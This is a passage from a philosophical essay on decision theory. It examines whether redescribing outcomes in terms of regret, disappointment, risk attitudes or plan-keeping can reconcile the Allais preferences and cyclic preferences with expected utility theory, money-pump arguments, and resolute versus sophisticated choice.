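The usual way to reconcile a preference for Safe 1 and Risky 2 with the sure-thing principle is to relabel one outcome. An agent who takes Risky 1 and draws ball 11 gets nothing after refusing a certain fortune, so we relabel that outcome "0 with regret". We leave the 0 in Risky 2 unchanged, because an agent who faced the second pair would probably have ended up with nothing anyway. The two risky gambles now differ on ball 11 as well as on balls 12 to 100. Changing the shared part of the first pair therefore no longer produces the second pair, and the sure-thing principle doesn't apply. But this relabelling would also allow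 an agent to prefer Risky 1 and Safe 2, which regret doesn't explain.

### Regret on the other balls

Baccelli and Mongin object that such redescriptions are incomplete. Their objection applies here, because an agent who plays safe may regret doing so if it draws one of balls 1 to 10.

Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million a utility of 1, and 500 million a utility of 1.2. Let a be the utility the agent loses through regret if it plays safe and draws one of balls 1 to 10. Let b be the utility it loses if it takes the risk and draws ball 11. In either pair, it prefers the safe gamble if

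0.10 (1 − a) + 0.01 > 0.10 × 1.2 − 0.01 b,

which simplifies to b > 1 + 10a. The factor of ten is there because ten balls cause the first kind of regret and only one causes the second.

If the agent never regrets playing safe, a is 0, and it plays safe whenever b is more than 1. If a is 0.1, b has to be more than 2. The Allais choices require b to be above this threshold in the first pair and below it in the second. Writing "with regret" in the table doesn't show whether b meets both conditions.

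### A theory of regret

In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), Bell explored the possibility that expected utility theory only seems to fail because money alone doesn't fully describe outcomes. People may give up some money to avoid learning later that another choice would have been better. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year.

In a simple version, an agent who receives x when the other gamble would have paid y gets a total utility of

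u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)).

R is negative if the agent has done worse than it would have with the other gamble, and positive if it has done better. The agent averages this total over all the balls and takes the gamble with the higher average.

The two gambles in each pair pay the same on balls 12 to 100, so these balls add the same amount to both averages. On balls 1 to 11, the agent makes the same comparisons in both pairs, so it must choose the safe gamble both times or the risky gamble both times. Baccelli and Mongin get the same result from a rule that minimises the largest possible regret.

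So regret theory gives no reason to relabel only one of the zeros. In both pairs, an agent that loses on ball 11 would have had 100 million if it had chosen differently. The relabelling relied on how likely the agent was to end up with nothing, which this formula does not include.

There is an exception if each gamble has its own separate draw, as Loomes and Sugden assumed in 1982. Suppose R(z) = z³, with the same utilities as before. When one ball settles both gambles, the safe gamble is ahead by 0.0084 in each pair. With separate draws, the safe gamble is still ahead by 0.0084 in the first pair, but the risky gamble is ahead by about 0.12 in the second, because a win of 500 million in Risky 2 now usually coincides with a zero in Safe 2. That makes the safe gamble much easier to regret. The theory then reproduces the Allais choices, but our table no longer describes the gambles, because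 in the table one ball decides what both of them pay.

Regret theory also conflicts with transitivity. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derives a form of it for choices between two options from axioms similar to Savage's, but without transitivity. Suppose three states are equally likely, and three gambles have these utilities:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
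|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A does worse than B by 1 in two states and better by 2 in the third. With R(z) = z³, one large regret outweighs two small ones, so the agent prefers A to B and, for the same reason, B to C and C to A. These preferences form the same kind of cycle as those of Herb, the investor who judged each share by its alternative. We could remove the cycle by splitting the outcomes, but regret theorists keep the payoffs as they are and give up transitivity.

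### A theory of disappointment

Regret comes from comparing what you got with what another choice would have given you, and disappointment from comparing it with what you expected from the choice you made. In *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, Loomes and Sugden (1986) propose that disappointment lowers the utility of an outcome that falls short of a person's expectation, and elation raises the utility of one that exceeds it.

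There are several ways to measure the expectation. Baccelli and Mongin use a model from Bell that compares the payment with the gamble's average payment. Chauveau and Nalpas, in *A Theory of Disappointment*, use the gamble's expected utility instead. If we use expected utility and leave out elation for simplicity, the value of an outcome x in a gamble L is

u(x) − k × max(EU(L) − u(x), 0),

where EU(L) is the gamble's expected utility and k is the strength of disappointment. If k is 0.75 and the utilities are still 0, 1 and 1.2, the gambles have these values:

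| Gamble | Expected utility | Average shortfall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Risky 1 | 1.01 | 0.019 | 0.996 |
| Safe 2 | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.037 |
| Risky 2 | 0.12 | 0.108 | 0.039 |

This agent chooses Safe 1 and Risky 2, the choices Allais thought reasonable. Baccelli and Mongin also say that disappointment can produce these choices, but they use a rule based only on each gamble's worst result. That rule favours Safe 2, because someone who gets nothing is 11 million short of the average payment in Safe 2 and 50 million short in Risky 2. Their conclusion still holds if we average over all the results, as we did here.

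However, the agent violates the sure-thing principle, because the part that both gambles share affects the choice. When balls 12 to 100 pay 100 million, the agent expects much more from the risky gamble, so getting nothing on ball 11 is a bigger disappointment.

Baccelli and Mongin see a dilemma. Regret theory keeps the sure-thing principle but can't reproduce the Allais choices, except when the draws are separate, while disappointment theory reproduces the choices but violates the principle. They think this is worse than the case of Sen's polite guest, where redescribing the outcomes at least avoided violating the condition on choice.

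A defender of redescription could add the exact disappointment to every outcome. On balls 12 to 100, Safe 1 would then pay "100 with no shortfall", and Risky 1 would pay "100 with a shortfall of 0.01". The two gambles would no longer share any outcomes, so the sure-thing principle wouldn't apply to them and they couldn't violate it. We would also have to work out each gamble's expected utility before we could describe its outcomes. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, think it more natural to leave the outcomes alone and include feelings when we evaluate them, as theories of regret and disappointment already do.

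### Does disappointment make plans consistent?

Loomes and Sugden say their model can predict many violations of the standard axioms, including the sure-thing principle. They defend these violations as rational and dynamically consistent. In our simpler model, disappointment doesn't always produce consistent plans.

Return to the two-stage trees, where the agent learns the colour of the ball before it chooses. Suppose it remembers what it expected before the draw and measures disappointment from there. In the second tree, it plans to gamble, and its expected utility is 0.12. If it draws a white ball, the sure money is worth 1 and the gamble is worth

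(10/11) × 1.2 − (1/11) × 0.75 × 0.12 ≈ 1.083,

so it gambles as planned.

In the first tree, it plans to take the sure money and expects a utility of 1. After a white ball, the gamble is worth

(10/11) × 1.2 − (1/11) × 0.75 × 1 ≈ 1.023,

which is more than the sure money, so it abandons its plan.

At the start of the first tree, this agent would most like to expect 100 million for certain and then gamble anyway, a combination worth 1.0025. But it can't expect to take the sure money while intending to gamble. Once it intends to gamble, it expects a utility of 1.01, so it will be slightly disappointed if it draws an orange ball and gets only 100 million, and the plan's value falls to 0.996.

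We showed earlier that an agent with fixed utilities for complete histories wouldn't reverse its ranking. In that argument, an orange ball was worth the same under either plan, which is no longer true if the plan affects how the agent feels about an orange ball. This isn't a counterexample to Loomes and Sugden, because their model includes elation and ours doesn't. But including disappointment in the outcome doesn't by itself guarantee dynamic consistency.

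Mongin and Baccelli use the same two stages to argue against relabelling only one of the zeros. Someone who draws a white ball, gambles and loses has missed 500 million in either tree, so they have no reason to feel bad only in the first. Mongin and Baccelli say that "bygones are bygones", so the agent needn't think about what an orange ball would have paid. Expected utility theory also assumes plan reduction, on which only the overall lottery matters, so if the two zeros are the same in the trees, they must be the same in the table.

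This argument applies separability to feelings. Before the draw, the agent with Risky 1 had a 99 per cent chance of at least 100 million, while the agent with Risky 2 had only a 10 per cent chance of winning anything. The first agent might well feel worse about ending up with nothing. We would have to study people to find out whether they forget their earlier expectations that quickly.

### Buchak's theory of risk

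An agent might also avoid a gamble because it gives the worse results more weight than their probabilities, even if it won't feel regret or disappointment. Buchak developed a theory of such agents. Briggs (2015), reviewing her book *Risk and Rationality*, writes that Buchak presents the theory as a rival account of ideal rationality rather than as a description of how people choose.

To calculate a gamble's risk-weighted expected utility, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. We then move up through the better outcomes, adding each improvement in utility multiplied by a weight. In expected utility theory, the weight is the probability p of doing at least that well. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², for example, an improvement with a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of 1/4.

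For this example, suppose 500 million has a utility of 2, and nothing and 100 million still have utilities of 0 and 1. Risky 1 then has a risk-weighted value of

0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0 |
| Risky 1 | 1.09 | 0.9901 | 0.0999 |
| Safe 2 | 0.11 | 0.0121 | 0.0979 |
| Risky 2 | 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.1800 |

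An ordinary expected utility maximiser with these utilities would take the risky gamble in both pairs. Buchak's agent takes Safe 1 and Risky 2.

In the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* in 2015, Richard Pettigrew argued that expected utility theory can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's theory can if we redescribe the outcomes. One simple way to do this is to treat the last column of the table as the cost of taking a risk. We include the gamble in the description of each outcome and subtract its cost:

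u*(x, L) = u(x) − [EU(L) − REU(L)],

where REU(L) is the gamble's risk-weighted value. If we average u* over the outcomes of L, the two expected utilities cancel and we get REU(L). A certain 100 million still has a utility of 1, but 100 million won from Risky 1 has a utility of about 0.90. Paul Weirich had already argued in 1986 that the description of an outcome should include the risk the agent took.

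Buchak replied in the same journal that expected utility theory still can't capture these preferences, and that people who have them are rational. She also answered Briggs, who had argued that people who follow her theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak rejected both criticisms but accepted that they had drawn attention to some drawbacks of her theory.

The formula for u* works for any theory that assigns values to gambles if we replace REU(L) with that theory's values. So the fact that expected utility theory can accommodate Buchak's agent in this way counts little in its favour. Schwarz suggests a more informative approach to predicting behaviour, which keeps the expected utility rule but restricts the utility function. He cites Pettigrew's version of Buchak's theory as an example. In our formula, the restriction would be that every cost must come from the same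 function r.

Whether u* describes the agent's values correctly depends on what the agent cares about. If the agent has won 100 million from Risky 1 and the money is in the bank, u* assigns this outcome a lower utility than receiving the same money for certain. That is correct if the agent dislikes having taken a risk. But the agent may not care how it got the money, and may have been cautious only when deciding which gamble to take. Buchak's theory seems to describe that agent better, because r affects how it chooses between gambles without changing what each prize is worth.

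### What might have been

In 2017, Bradley and Stefánsson defended the more general view that how desirable an outcome is can depend on what might have happened instead. They extended Jeffrey's decision theory so that the detailed outcomes it averages over can include facts about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Getting nothing can then be worse if you could have had a fortune, so someone with the Allais preferences can still be choosing the most desirable option.

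Getting ordinary expected utility back requires further conditions, including that what might have happened doesn't affect how good the actual outcome is. According to Mongin and Baccelli, Bradley's book of the same year calls the conditions for expected utility "very demanding". They add that the article takes an even stronger stand against the view that rational agents should follow expected utility theory.

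But whether the two zeros in the Allais table differ depends on which possibilities the agent considers. In both pairs, if the agent takes the risky gamble and draws ball 11, the safer gamble would have paid 100 million. So the two zeros are still the same if the agent only considers what the same ball would have paid. For them to differ, it has to care about something else, such as having refused a guarantee.

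### What could prove these theories wrong

In *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, Loomes and Sugden (1987) complained that much of the existing evidence came from experiments designed with the standard theory in mind. They reported their own experiment, designed to test for regret and disappointment and compare their importance.

The theories make different predictions if we change how the gambles are drawn but keep their probabilities the same. Suppose we offer someone Safe 2 and Risky 2, first with one ball drawn for both gambles, and then with a separate draw for each. In our example with R(z) = z³, regret theory predicts that they will switch from the safe gamble to the risky one. Our disappointment model and Buchak's theory predict that they won't, because in both, a gamble's value depends only on its own prizes and probabilities.

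We can test Buchak's theory further by raising the prize on balls 12 to 100. Suppose both gambles in a pair pay c million on those balls, where c is at least 500, and 0 still has a utility of 0. The risk-weighted value of the safe gamble minus that of the risky one is

u(100) × [1 − r(0.89)] − u(500) × [r(0.99) − r(0.89)].

Because the prize c has dropped out, raising it from 500 to 1,000 can't change which gamble the agent prefers, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. If someone does switch, and we can rule out a slip or a change of taste, Buchak's theory is wrong about them.

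Pettigrew's version fails the same test if all the utility penalties have to come from one function r. If we may choose a new penalty for every gamble, we can fit the switch after it happens, but we couldn't have predicted it. Relabelling the zero on ball 11 has the same problem, because the label doesn't specify how bad the regret is or when else it occurs. We can't predict the Allais choices from Bradley and Stefánsson's view either until we say which missed possibilities matter to the agent and how much.

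## Can an agent with finely described outcomes still be money-pumped?

Splitting "home" into two outcomes removed the contradiction from Maurice's preferences. A money pump looks like a more practical test of whether the problem is gone. If the finer description only hides a fault in his preferences, someone should still be able to take his money by offering him the right trades.

### Maurice changes his booking

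Maurice has booked a week at home. A travel company offers to change it from home to mountaineering, then from mountaineering to Rome, and from Rome back to home. Each change costs 1, and the company makes the next offer only if he accepted the last one. As before, Maurice prefers mountaineering to home, Rome to mountaineering, and home to Rome. We'll assume fees this small never change his mind. If he considers each offer by itself, he accepts all three and ends up at home again, having paid 3.

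Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, shows that an agent with cyclic preferences can escape this pump if it knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards. Maurice would reason like this:

- At the third offer, he would swap Rome for home and end up at home, 3 poorer.
- Accepting the second offer therefore means staying at home, 3 poorer, while refusing it means going mountaineering, 1 poorer. He prefers mountaineering, so he would refuse.
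- Accepting the first offer therefore means going mountaineering, 1 poorer, while refusing it means staying at home. He accepts.

Maurice pays once, for a holiday he prefers to the one he had. Foresight is enough to stop the money pump here, even though his preferences are still cyclic and we haven't redescribed any outcomes.

It doesn't stop every money pump. In another of Rabinowicz's examples, the company repeats any offer that Maurice refuses, up to a total of three offers. Maurice will accept the last offer, whatever it is. Working backwards, he finds that refusing the first offer would take him to Rome, 2 poorer, while accepting it would leave him at home, 3 poorer. He prefers the second outcome, so he accepts all three offers even though he foresees the result.

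That argument assumes Maurice would keep trusting his later choices even after making an irrational one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, avoids the assumption by putting the payment first. Maurice can pay 1 to keep his week at home and hear no more offers. If he doesn't pay, the company offers him Rome for free, and if he refuses Rome, it offers him mountaineering for free. If he refuses everything, he stays at home and pays nothing. He would choose mountaineering over home at the last offer, so he would accept Rome at the offer before it. His first choice is therefore between Rome and paying 1 to stay at home, and he pays. One fee is enough for the argument, since he could have stayed at home for free. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* likewise drops all but one of the payments in the standard pump as superfluous.

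### The same offers with finer outcomes

Suppose Maurice cares about cowardice. Home without cowardice has a utility of 30, Rome 20, mountaineering 10 and home with cowardice 0, and each fee subtracts 1. We still have to decide when he counts as a coward, because in the original example he made a single choice between two holidays, but here he gives up mountaineering for Rome and then Rome for home.

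Perhaps staying at home is cowardly only if mountaineering was the last thing he turned down. Then accepting all three offers gets him home without cowardice, which is worth 27 after the fees. Stopping in Rome is worth 18, stopping at mountaineering is worth 9, and refusing the first offer is worth 0. He accepts all three whether or not he looks ahead.

Or perhaps staying at home is cowardly if he has given up mountaineering at any point. Then the third trade would take him from 18 to −3, so he refuses it and goes to Rome.

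| What the outcomes include | Without foresight | With foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the holiday and the fees | Home, 3 poorer | Mountaineering, 1 poorer |
| Cowardice, if he turned down mountaineering last | Home without cowardice, 3 poorer | The same |
| Cowardice, if he ever gave up mountaineering | Rome, 2 poorer | The same |

With either of the finer descriptions, Maurice gets the best outcome his choices could lead to. So does any agent that looks ahead and keeps a single ranking of final outcomes, as long as the tree is finite and has no chance events. Such an agent never pays for something it could have had for free, so repeating the offers or asking for payment first doesn't help the company. Maurice may still pay 1 at the start to stay at home, but the fee buys him a week at home without cowardice. He couldn't have had that for free, because the only free way to stay at home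 is to refuse mountaineering.

Foresight changed which trades Maurice made, but describing the outcomes more finely may change only what he gets for his money. In the second row of the table, he makes the same three trades and pays the same three fees as the Maurice who was money-pumped, so the company couldn't distinguish the two cases from its accounts.

The cycle could start again once Maurice is back home. Refusing a new offer of mountaineering would make him a coward, so he would pay another 3 to go round a second time. With these utilities, he pays all 6 even if he knows about both rounds in advance. The trade is strange because the company makes his week at home less valuable just by mentioning mountains, then charges him to restore its value. But if Maurice really minds being a coward in this way, he should blame the company rather than his preferences.

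### When earlier trades change the next one

Maurice's defence depends on cowardice, but the philosopher Frederic Schick gave a more general reply in 1986. In Gustafsson's account, someone can prefer A at a small price to B, but prefer B to paying for A when they could have kept A for free. Rabinowicz cites Schick for the related point that a package of bets can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Rabinowicz's own example is that a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and fork are more useful than two knives.

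So earlier trades can change what the next trade is worth. Maurice might pay 1 to swap Rome for home on an ordinary day, but not after paying 2 to get from home to Rome. This reply doesn't depend on cowardice, so it would work equally well for Alex, who traded computers in a circle, and for Herb, who traded shares.

It also affects a pump that doesn't use backward induction. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty uses dominance reasoning instead, to avoid the objection that an agent with foresight would refuse to trade. According to Rabinowicz, Dougherty's pump works only on agents who have cyclic preferences over packages of several things and whose preferences about one part of a package don't depend on the other parts. Schick's reply denies this independence.

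Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so he can't answer Schick by saying that the outcomes are too detailed. If Maurice cares about cowardice, "home" is not a complete outcome. Gustafsson accepts that once outcomes include facts about the rest of the decision tree, the trees his arguments use may no longer be possible, and the agent may no longer have the preferences the arguments assume.

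The pump where Maurice pays first has both problems. It requires a version of home that is just like the free one except that Maurice has less money. But he has to refuse mountaineering to stay home for free, and he doesn't if he pays at the start, so the two outcomes differ in more than the fee. We can't repair the tree by putting "home without cowardice" at the end of the free path, because that path includes the refusal.

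Gustafsson's main example avoids this difficulty. Someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, and in both cases she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. Her preferences are cyclic. If she cares only about taste and sugar, a cup with one lump is the same outcome whatever else she could have had, so anyone can offer her the trades the pump needs.

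She could still give Schick's reply that she minds having paid for a cup she could have kept. To rule this out, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. This differs from Broome's principle only if two outcomes are so unlike each other that it would be irrational either to prefer one or to be indifferent. Such outcomes would count as the same under Broome's principle but as different under Gustafsson's.

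Gustafsson then argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped. By the time of the last trade, the agent can no longer keep the first cup for free. He acknowledges that this claim goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality, because it limits what people may reasonably want.

Even if he is right about this, Maurice can keep his defence. Gustafsson agrees that Machina's mother may count a child getting a treat fairly and getting it unfairly as different outcomes, if it is rational to prefer fairness. Likewise, if it is rational to mind being a coward, then the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes, and Maurice hasn't paid for something he could have had for free. We have to decide whether his concern is rational before we can say whether the company has pumped him, so we can't use the pump to decide whether it is rational.

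### What the Humean stands to lose

Mamou tried to save the Humean view by applying the axioms only to descriptions that include everything relevant to the agent. Filipović (2023) argues in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* that this solution conflicts with money-pump arguments, which are among the standard reasons for accepting the axioms. In his view, Humeans must either accept Broome's conclusions or stop relying on money pumps to justify the axioms, and he thinks both options are bad for them.

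In his later article, Filipović says that money pumps can help to justify transitivity only if we describe outcomes as exchangeable commodities. That seems right, but some people care only about things they can exchange. The coffee drinker may be one of them. If so, her full description of an outcome describes something she can buy and sell. If Herb wants only a higher return, he has done badly by his own standard, because he ends up with the share he started with and, after three fees, a lower return. If he also hates turning down certain shares, the fees may be worth paying.

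So a Humean can still use a money pump against agents who don't care about what they turned down. But this doesn't justify requiring transitivity of everyone, and a Humean can't tell agents who do care that they ought to care about less. Filipović mentions that one could also defend the axioms as intuitively plausible or as having the same status as laws of logic. Maurice's example challenges the claim of intuitive plausibility, since his cyclic preferences seem reasonable.

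Philosophers also dispute how much Humeans would lose, because even the original argument may not show that cyclic preferences are irrational. Isaac Levi argued that an agent facing repeated offers never has the option of refusing them all. It can only refuse the present offer and predict what it will do about the rest. In his view, the money the agent loses is a kind of tax on its preferences and doesn't make them irrational. Rabinowicz replies that we can suppose the agent is able to settle the whole sequence at once but never does. He concludes only that people should avoid cyclic preferences if they are going to make their decisions one at a time. An agent that chose the whole sequence together would never choose to end up where it started with less money.

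In *Money Pumps*, Sobel (2001) considers George, whose ability to reason backwards protects him from the ordinary pump but makes him lose money in Rabinowicz's. George would be safe if he could resolutely choose a whole course of action. Sobel thinks that being unable to choose this way is a misfortune and not a fault.

Real people also don't seem to lose much money this way. Filipović cites work by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig that often finds no evidence that violating the axioms is costly. They also find that people don't let anyone pump them continually, but this doesn't worry Gustafsson. He says that if people escape by changing their preferences, they have learned the lesson of the argument. But someone who escapes because they cared about cowardice all along hasn't changed any preferences and has no such lesson to learn.

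### Frieda's contract

Similar arguments target agents whose preferences violate separability. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* discusses Frieda, a sophisticated chooser with the Allais preferences. In the second Allais tree she pays for the contract, so whatever happens she ends up a million francs poorer than if she had gambled without it. This violates state-wise dominance, the rule against choosing something that turns out worse whatever happens.

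The paper argues that Frieda's critics fail to show that this counts against her preferences, whether she values some uncertain prospects in themselves or only as ways of getting outcomes she likes.

The paper argues that if she values prospects in themselves, we can't defend even state-wise dominance as a general requirement. Someone who badly wants certainty might choose a sure result over a gamble that would be better in every state. Someone tossing a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy might refuse to add a free extra piece for only one of them, because that would make their chances less equal.

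This doesn't fully defend Frieda, who has neither desire. Before the draw, she would rather have the gamble without the fee than with it, so she does badly even by her own ranking of prospects. But this doesn't show that she should have separable preferences. If her aim at each moment is to get the best prospect still open to her, she should take the sure money after a white ball. Since she can foresee this, paying for the contract is the best she can do at the start. If her aim throughout is to do well by her ranking of the original prospects, she should refuse the contract and gamble after a white ball. Her mistake is then in how she chose, and she can correct it without changing her ranking. Hammond's argument requires her to meet both standards, but the paper finds no view of her aims that supports both. Even if she had both aims, she would have reason to compromise between them rather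 than drop the preferences that make them conflict.

If Frieda cares only about outcomes, losing a million francs in every state is clearly a failure by her own standard. But she still has a lot of freedom about risk. In the paper's example, the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies, chooses between 40 cookies and a coin toss for 100. Neither choice seems irrational, although it would be strange to give up 99 cookies for the same toss. Similarly, Frieda's preference for the sure money after a white ball isn't one of her ends, so she does nothing wrong by gambling despite it. She could also refuse the contract and then take the sure money. Either way, she avoids the sure loss and keeps her Allais preferences.

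A critic might say that if Frieda has to ignore a preference to avoid losing money, something is wrong with the preference. The paper can reply that many attitudes to risk are reasonable and that she need not act on the one she happens to have. This reply is fair if she cares only about outcomes, but it makes her preferences less important, because they no longer determine what she ought to do at each point in the tree.

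The argument that Frieda suffers a sure loss also depends on describing her outcomes as sums of money. The paper warns that if the description of an outcome can include the whole prospect it came from, there will be so many outcomes that it is hard to give choice under uncertainty any structure. It says we should limit such descriptions but doesn't say how.

The limit matters if Frieda has the utilities we used to test Hammond's theorem, which make nothing after refusing a sure fortune much worse than plain nothing. Without the contract, her best plan is to take the sure money if she draws a white ball, and that plan is worth 0.11. Signing the contract is worth 0.12 before the fee, because she commits herself before anyone offers her a sure fortune. She should sign if the fee lowers her expected utility by less than 0.01. If she then draws the ball on which the gamble loses, she is a million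 francs poorer than if she had gambled without the contract, but she hasn't refused a sure fortune. She is better off in that state by her own ranking, so the contract is no longer a sure loss.

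## Does resolute choice become sophisticated choice once plans are part of the outcome?

Frieda pays for a contract that makes her do what a resolute chooser would do without one. Suppose instead that she cared about keeping her plans. Having kept the plan would then be part of the outcome, and if it mattered enough to her, she could predict that she would gamble as planned and would not need the contract. She would still be a sophisticated chooser, but she would act just as the resolute chooser does.

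We can call this the collapse argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory comes close to making it. According to the entry, an agent may well think it important to honour past commitments, but this concern arguably belongs in the description of the outcomes, and so in the agent's preferences when it acts. Choosing against one's preferences to fulfil an earlier plan "would seem to defy the very notion of preference".

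### One episode, two or none

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who watches television during her coffee break. Beforehand, she would most like to watch one episode and then get back to work. She would rather watch nothing than watch two, because two would leave her work unfinished. But after the first episode she wants to see another, and once she has seen it she wishes she had stopped at one. Thoma gives only the rankings, so we'll make up some utilities:

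| Outcome | Beforehand | After the first episode |
|---|---|---|
| One episode | 10 | 10 |
| None | 6 | No longer possible |
| Two episodes | 2 | 12 |

A naive chooser plans to watch one episode but watches two. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would go on to the second, since 12 is more than 10. She therefore chooses between two episodes and none, and watches none. A resolute chooser watches one episode and stops.

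The sophisticated chooser watches no episodes, even though she prefers one to none at every point in the story. Thoma suggests that we can think of her as giving up the first episode to keep herself from watching a second.

Now suppose she values carrying out her plans, and that doing so adds 3 to any outcome.

| Outcome | Beforehand | After the first episode |
|---|---|---|
| One episode, as planned | 13 | 13 |
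| None, as planned | 9 | No longer possible |
| Two episodes, as planned | 5 | 15 |
| Two episodes, after planning one | 2 | 12 |

If she plans to watch one episode, she will later compare 13 with 12 and stop. The sophisticated chooser foresees this, so she makes that plan and watches one episode. The naive chooser makes and follows the same plan, so all three choosers now agree.

The argument also works for other decision trees. Suppose that carrying out a plan adds the same amount of value whichever plan it is. The agent then still ranks the same plan first at the start, but loses the added value if it abandons a plan. If this loss is always greater than what the agent could otherwise gain by abandoning its best plan, a sophisticated chooser can expect to finish that plan, and so adopts it.

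In our example, a value of 3 is enough only if the second episode isn't too tempting. Suppose the first episode ends on a cliffhanger, so that watching two is now worth 15. The viewer would break her plan, because keeping it is worth only 13. If she expects the cliffhanger, she watches nothing if she is a sophisticated chooser, but still watches one episode if she is a resolute one.

| Value of keeping a plan | Two episodes, after the first | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
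|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Two | None | One |
| 3 | 12 | One | One | One |
| 3 | 15 | Two | None | One |

We could make resolute and sophisticated choice agree again by raising the value of plan-keeping to 6. For any tree we already know, some number will be large enough, just as we could find utilities to fit any rule by counting steps. But if a person values keeping her plans at 3, a cliffhanger at the end of an episode doesn't double that value. So a sophisticated chooser who values her plans will act resolutely only when she values them enough.

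### What McClennen proposed

McClennen's account of resolute choice starts from three conditions on planning. Two are dynamic consistency and separability. The third is that an agent should end up with the same outcome whether it settles everything in one choice or makes several choices in turn, which is close to the attainability condition in Hammond's theorem. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, illustrates the three conditions with a tree of the same shape as the television example.

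McClennen proved that an agent meets all three conditions only if its preferences satisfy the standard theory, which requires them to be stable. The viewer's preferences aren't stable, so she has to break one of the conditions. If she is resolute, she gives up separability, as in the Allais tree, because without an earlier plan she would have watched the second episode.

McClennen recommends resoluteness only when an agent's present and future selves would both do worse without it. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls the standard he is applying intrapersonal optimality. The viewer qualifies because she prefers one episode to none both before and after the first episode, and a sophisticated chooser would get none.

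This still leaves the question of how she manages to stop. There are two ways to read McClennen's answer.

On the first reading, making a plan changes what she later prefers. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, cites McClennen's idea that the earlier self is a "controlling self" and the later self isn't completely independent of it. By deliberating, the agent arrives at a rule that guides her later choices and shapes her preferences to match. Michael Bratman has moved towards a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, he once held that rationality sometimes requires people to stick to a plan against their present preferences, but has since suggested that in such cases there may be rational pressure to change the preferences.

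On the second reading, her preferences stay as they were and she follows the plan anyway. DesRoches describes Joe, who is committed to eating healthily and has to choose between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. If Joe is resolute, he takes the fruit, knowing that he doesn't then consider it his best prospect.

The collapse argument succeeds on the first reading. If planning to watch one episode makes the viewer prefer to stop after it, a sophisticated chooser only has to predict that preference. She does what she wants to do at the time, whether she values keeping plans or planning has just made the second episode less appealing.

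On the second reading, the viewer still ranks two episodes (12) above one (10), but stops after one anyway. She counts as a sophisticated chooser only if we add the premise that whatever leads someone to act must be part of what they prefer.

This premise follows if we use the economists' definition of preference, on which you prefer whatever you would choose. The viewer then prefers to stop because she does stop. But on this definition nobody can act against a preference, so the second reading is ruled out from the start and the collapse argument has nothing left to prove.

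Alternatively, we could treat a preference as a judgement about which outcome is better and argue that her respect for the plan must be a judgement of this kind. That is harder to establish. A referee may want her home team to win and still award a penalty against it. She may prefer a fair defeat to an unfair victory, or she may just apply the rules without comparing the two results. A defender of the collapse argument has to explain why the second description can't be right for either the referee or the viewer.

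Even if it is right, the viewer can predict before her break that she will follow her rule, and plan to watch one episode for that reason. The resolute chooser and the sophisticated chooser therefore disagree only about what to do after the first episode.

The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory mentions another possibility, that defenders of resolute choice are thinking of trees in which the agent isn't really free to follow its preferences at the later choice points. In that case the plan binds the agent like a contract, and a sophisticated chooser would also plan to watch one episode.

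### Telling the two apart when they act alike

Suppose we watch two people who both stop after one episode every day. The first is a sophisticated chooser who adds 3 for keeping a plan and would rather stop. The second is resolute on the second reading, and would rather carry on but sticks to the plan to stop.

There may also be no plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman discuss someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing will never prevent her from finishing the memo, but too many seconds will. In their view, she needn't decide in advance when to stop. She only has to stop in time, and she is permitted to do so even when another second of surfing would be slightly better. A viewer could stop after one episode in the same way.

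Suppose instead that a colleague puts on the first episode before the viewer has thought about her break. The plan-valuing viewer has no plan to keep, so she compares 12 with 10 and watches another. It is less clear what a resolute viewer would do. McClennen allows, in a passage Piper discusses in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, that what an agent would have resolved to do can matter even if the agent never made a resolution. A resolute viewer who accepts this stops after one episode. We could get the plan-valuing viewer to stop too by giving her 3 points for doing what she would have planned, but those points would no longer represent the value of keeping a plan.

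The two viewers can also respond differently to a bad plan. Suppose there is time for only one episode, and each viewer has carelessly planned to watch a series worth 8 when another is worth 10. A viewer who adds 3 for keeping her plan watches the worse series, because 8 plus 3 is more than 10. But Gauthier and McClennen defend sticking to plans that the agent did well to adopt, so a resolute viewer who follows their view can switch to the better series.

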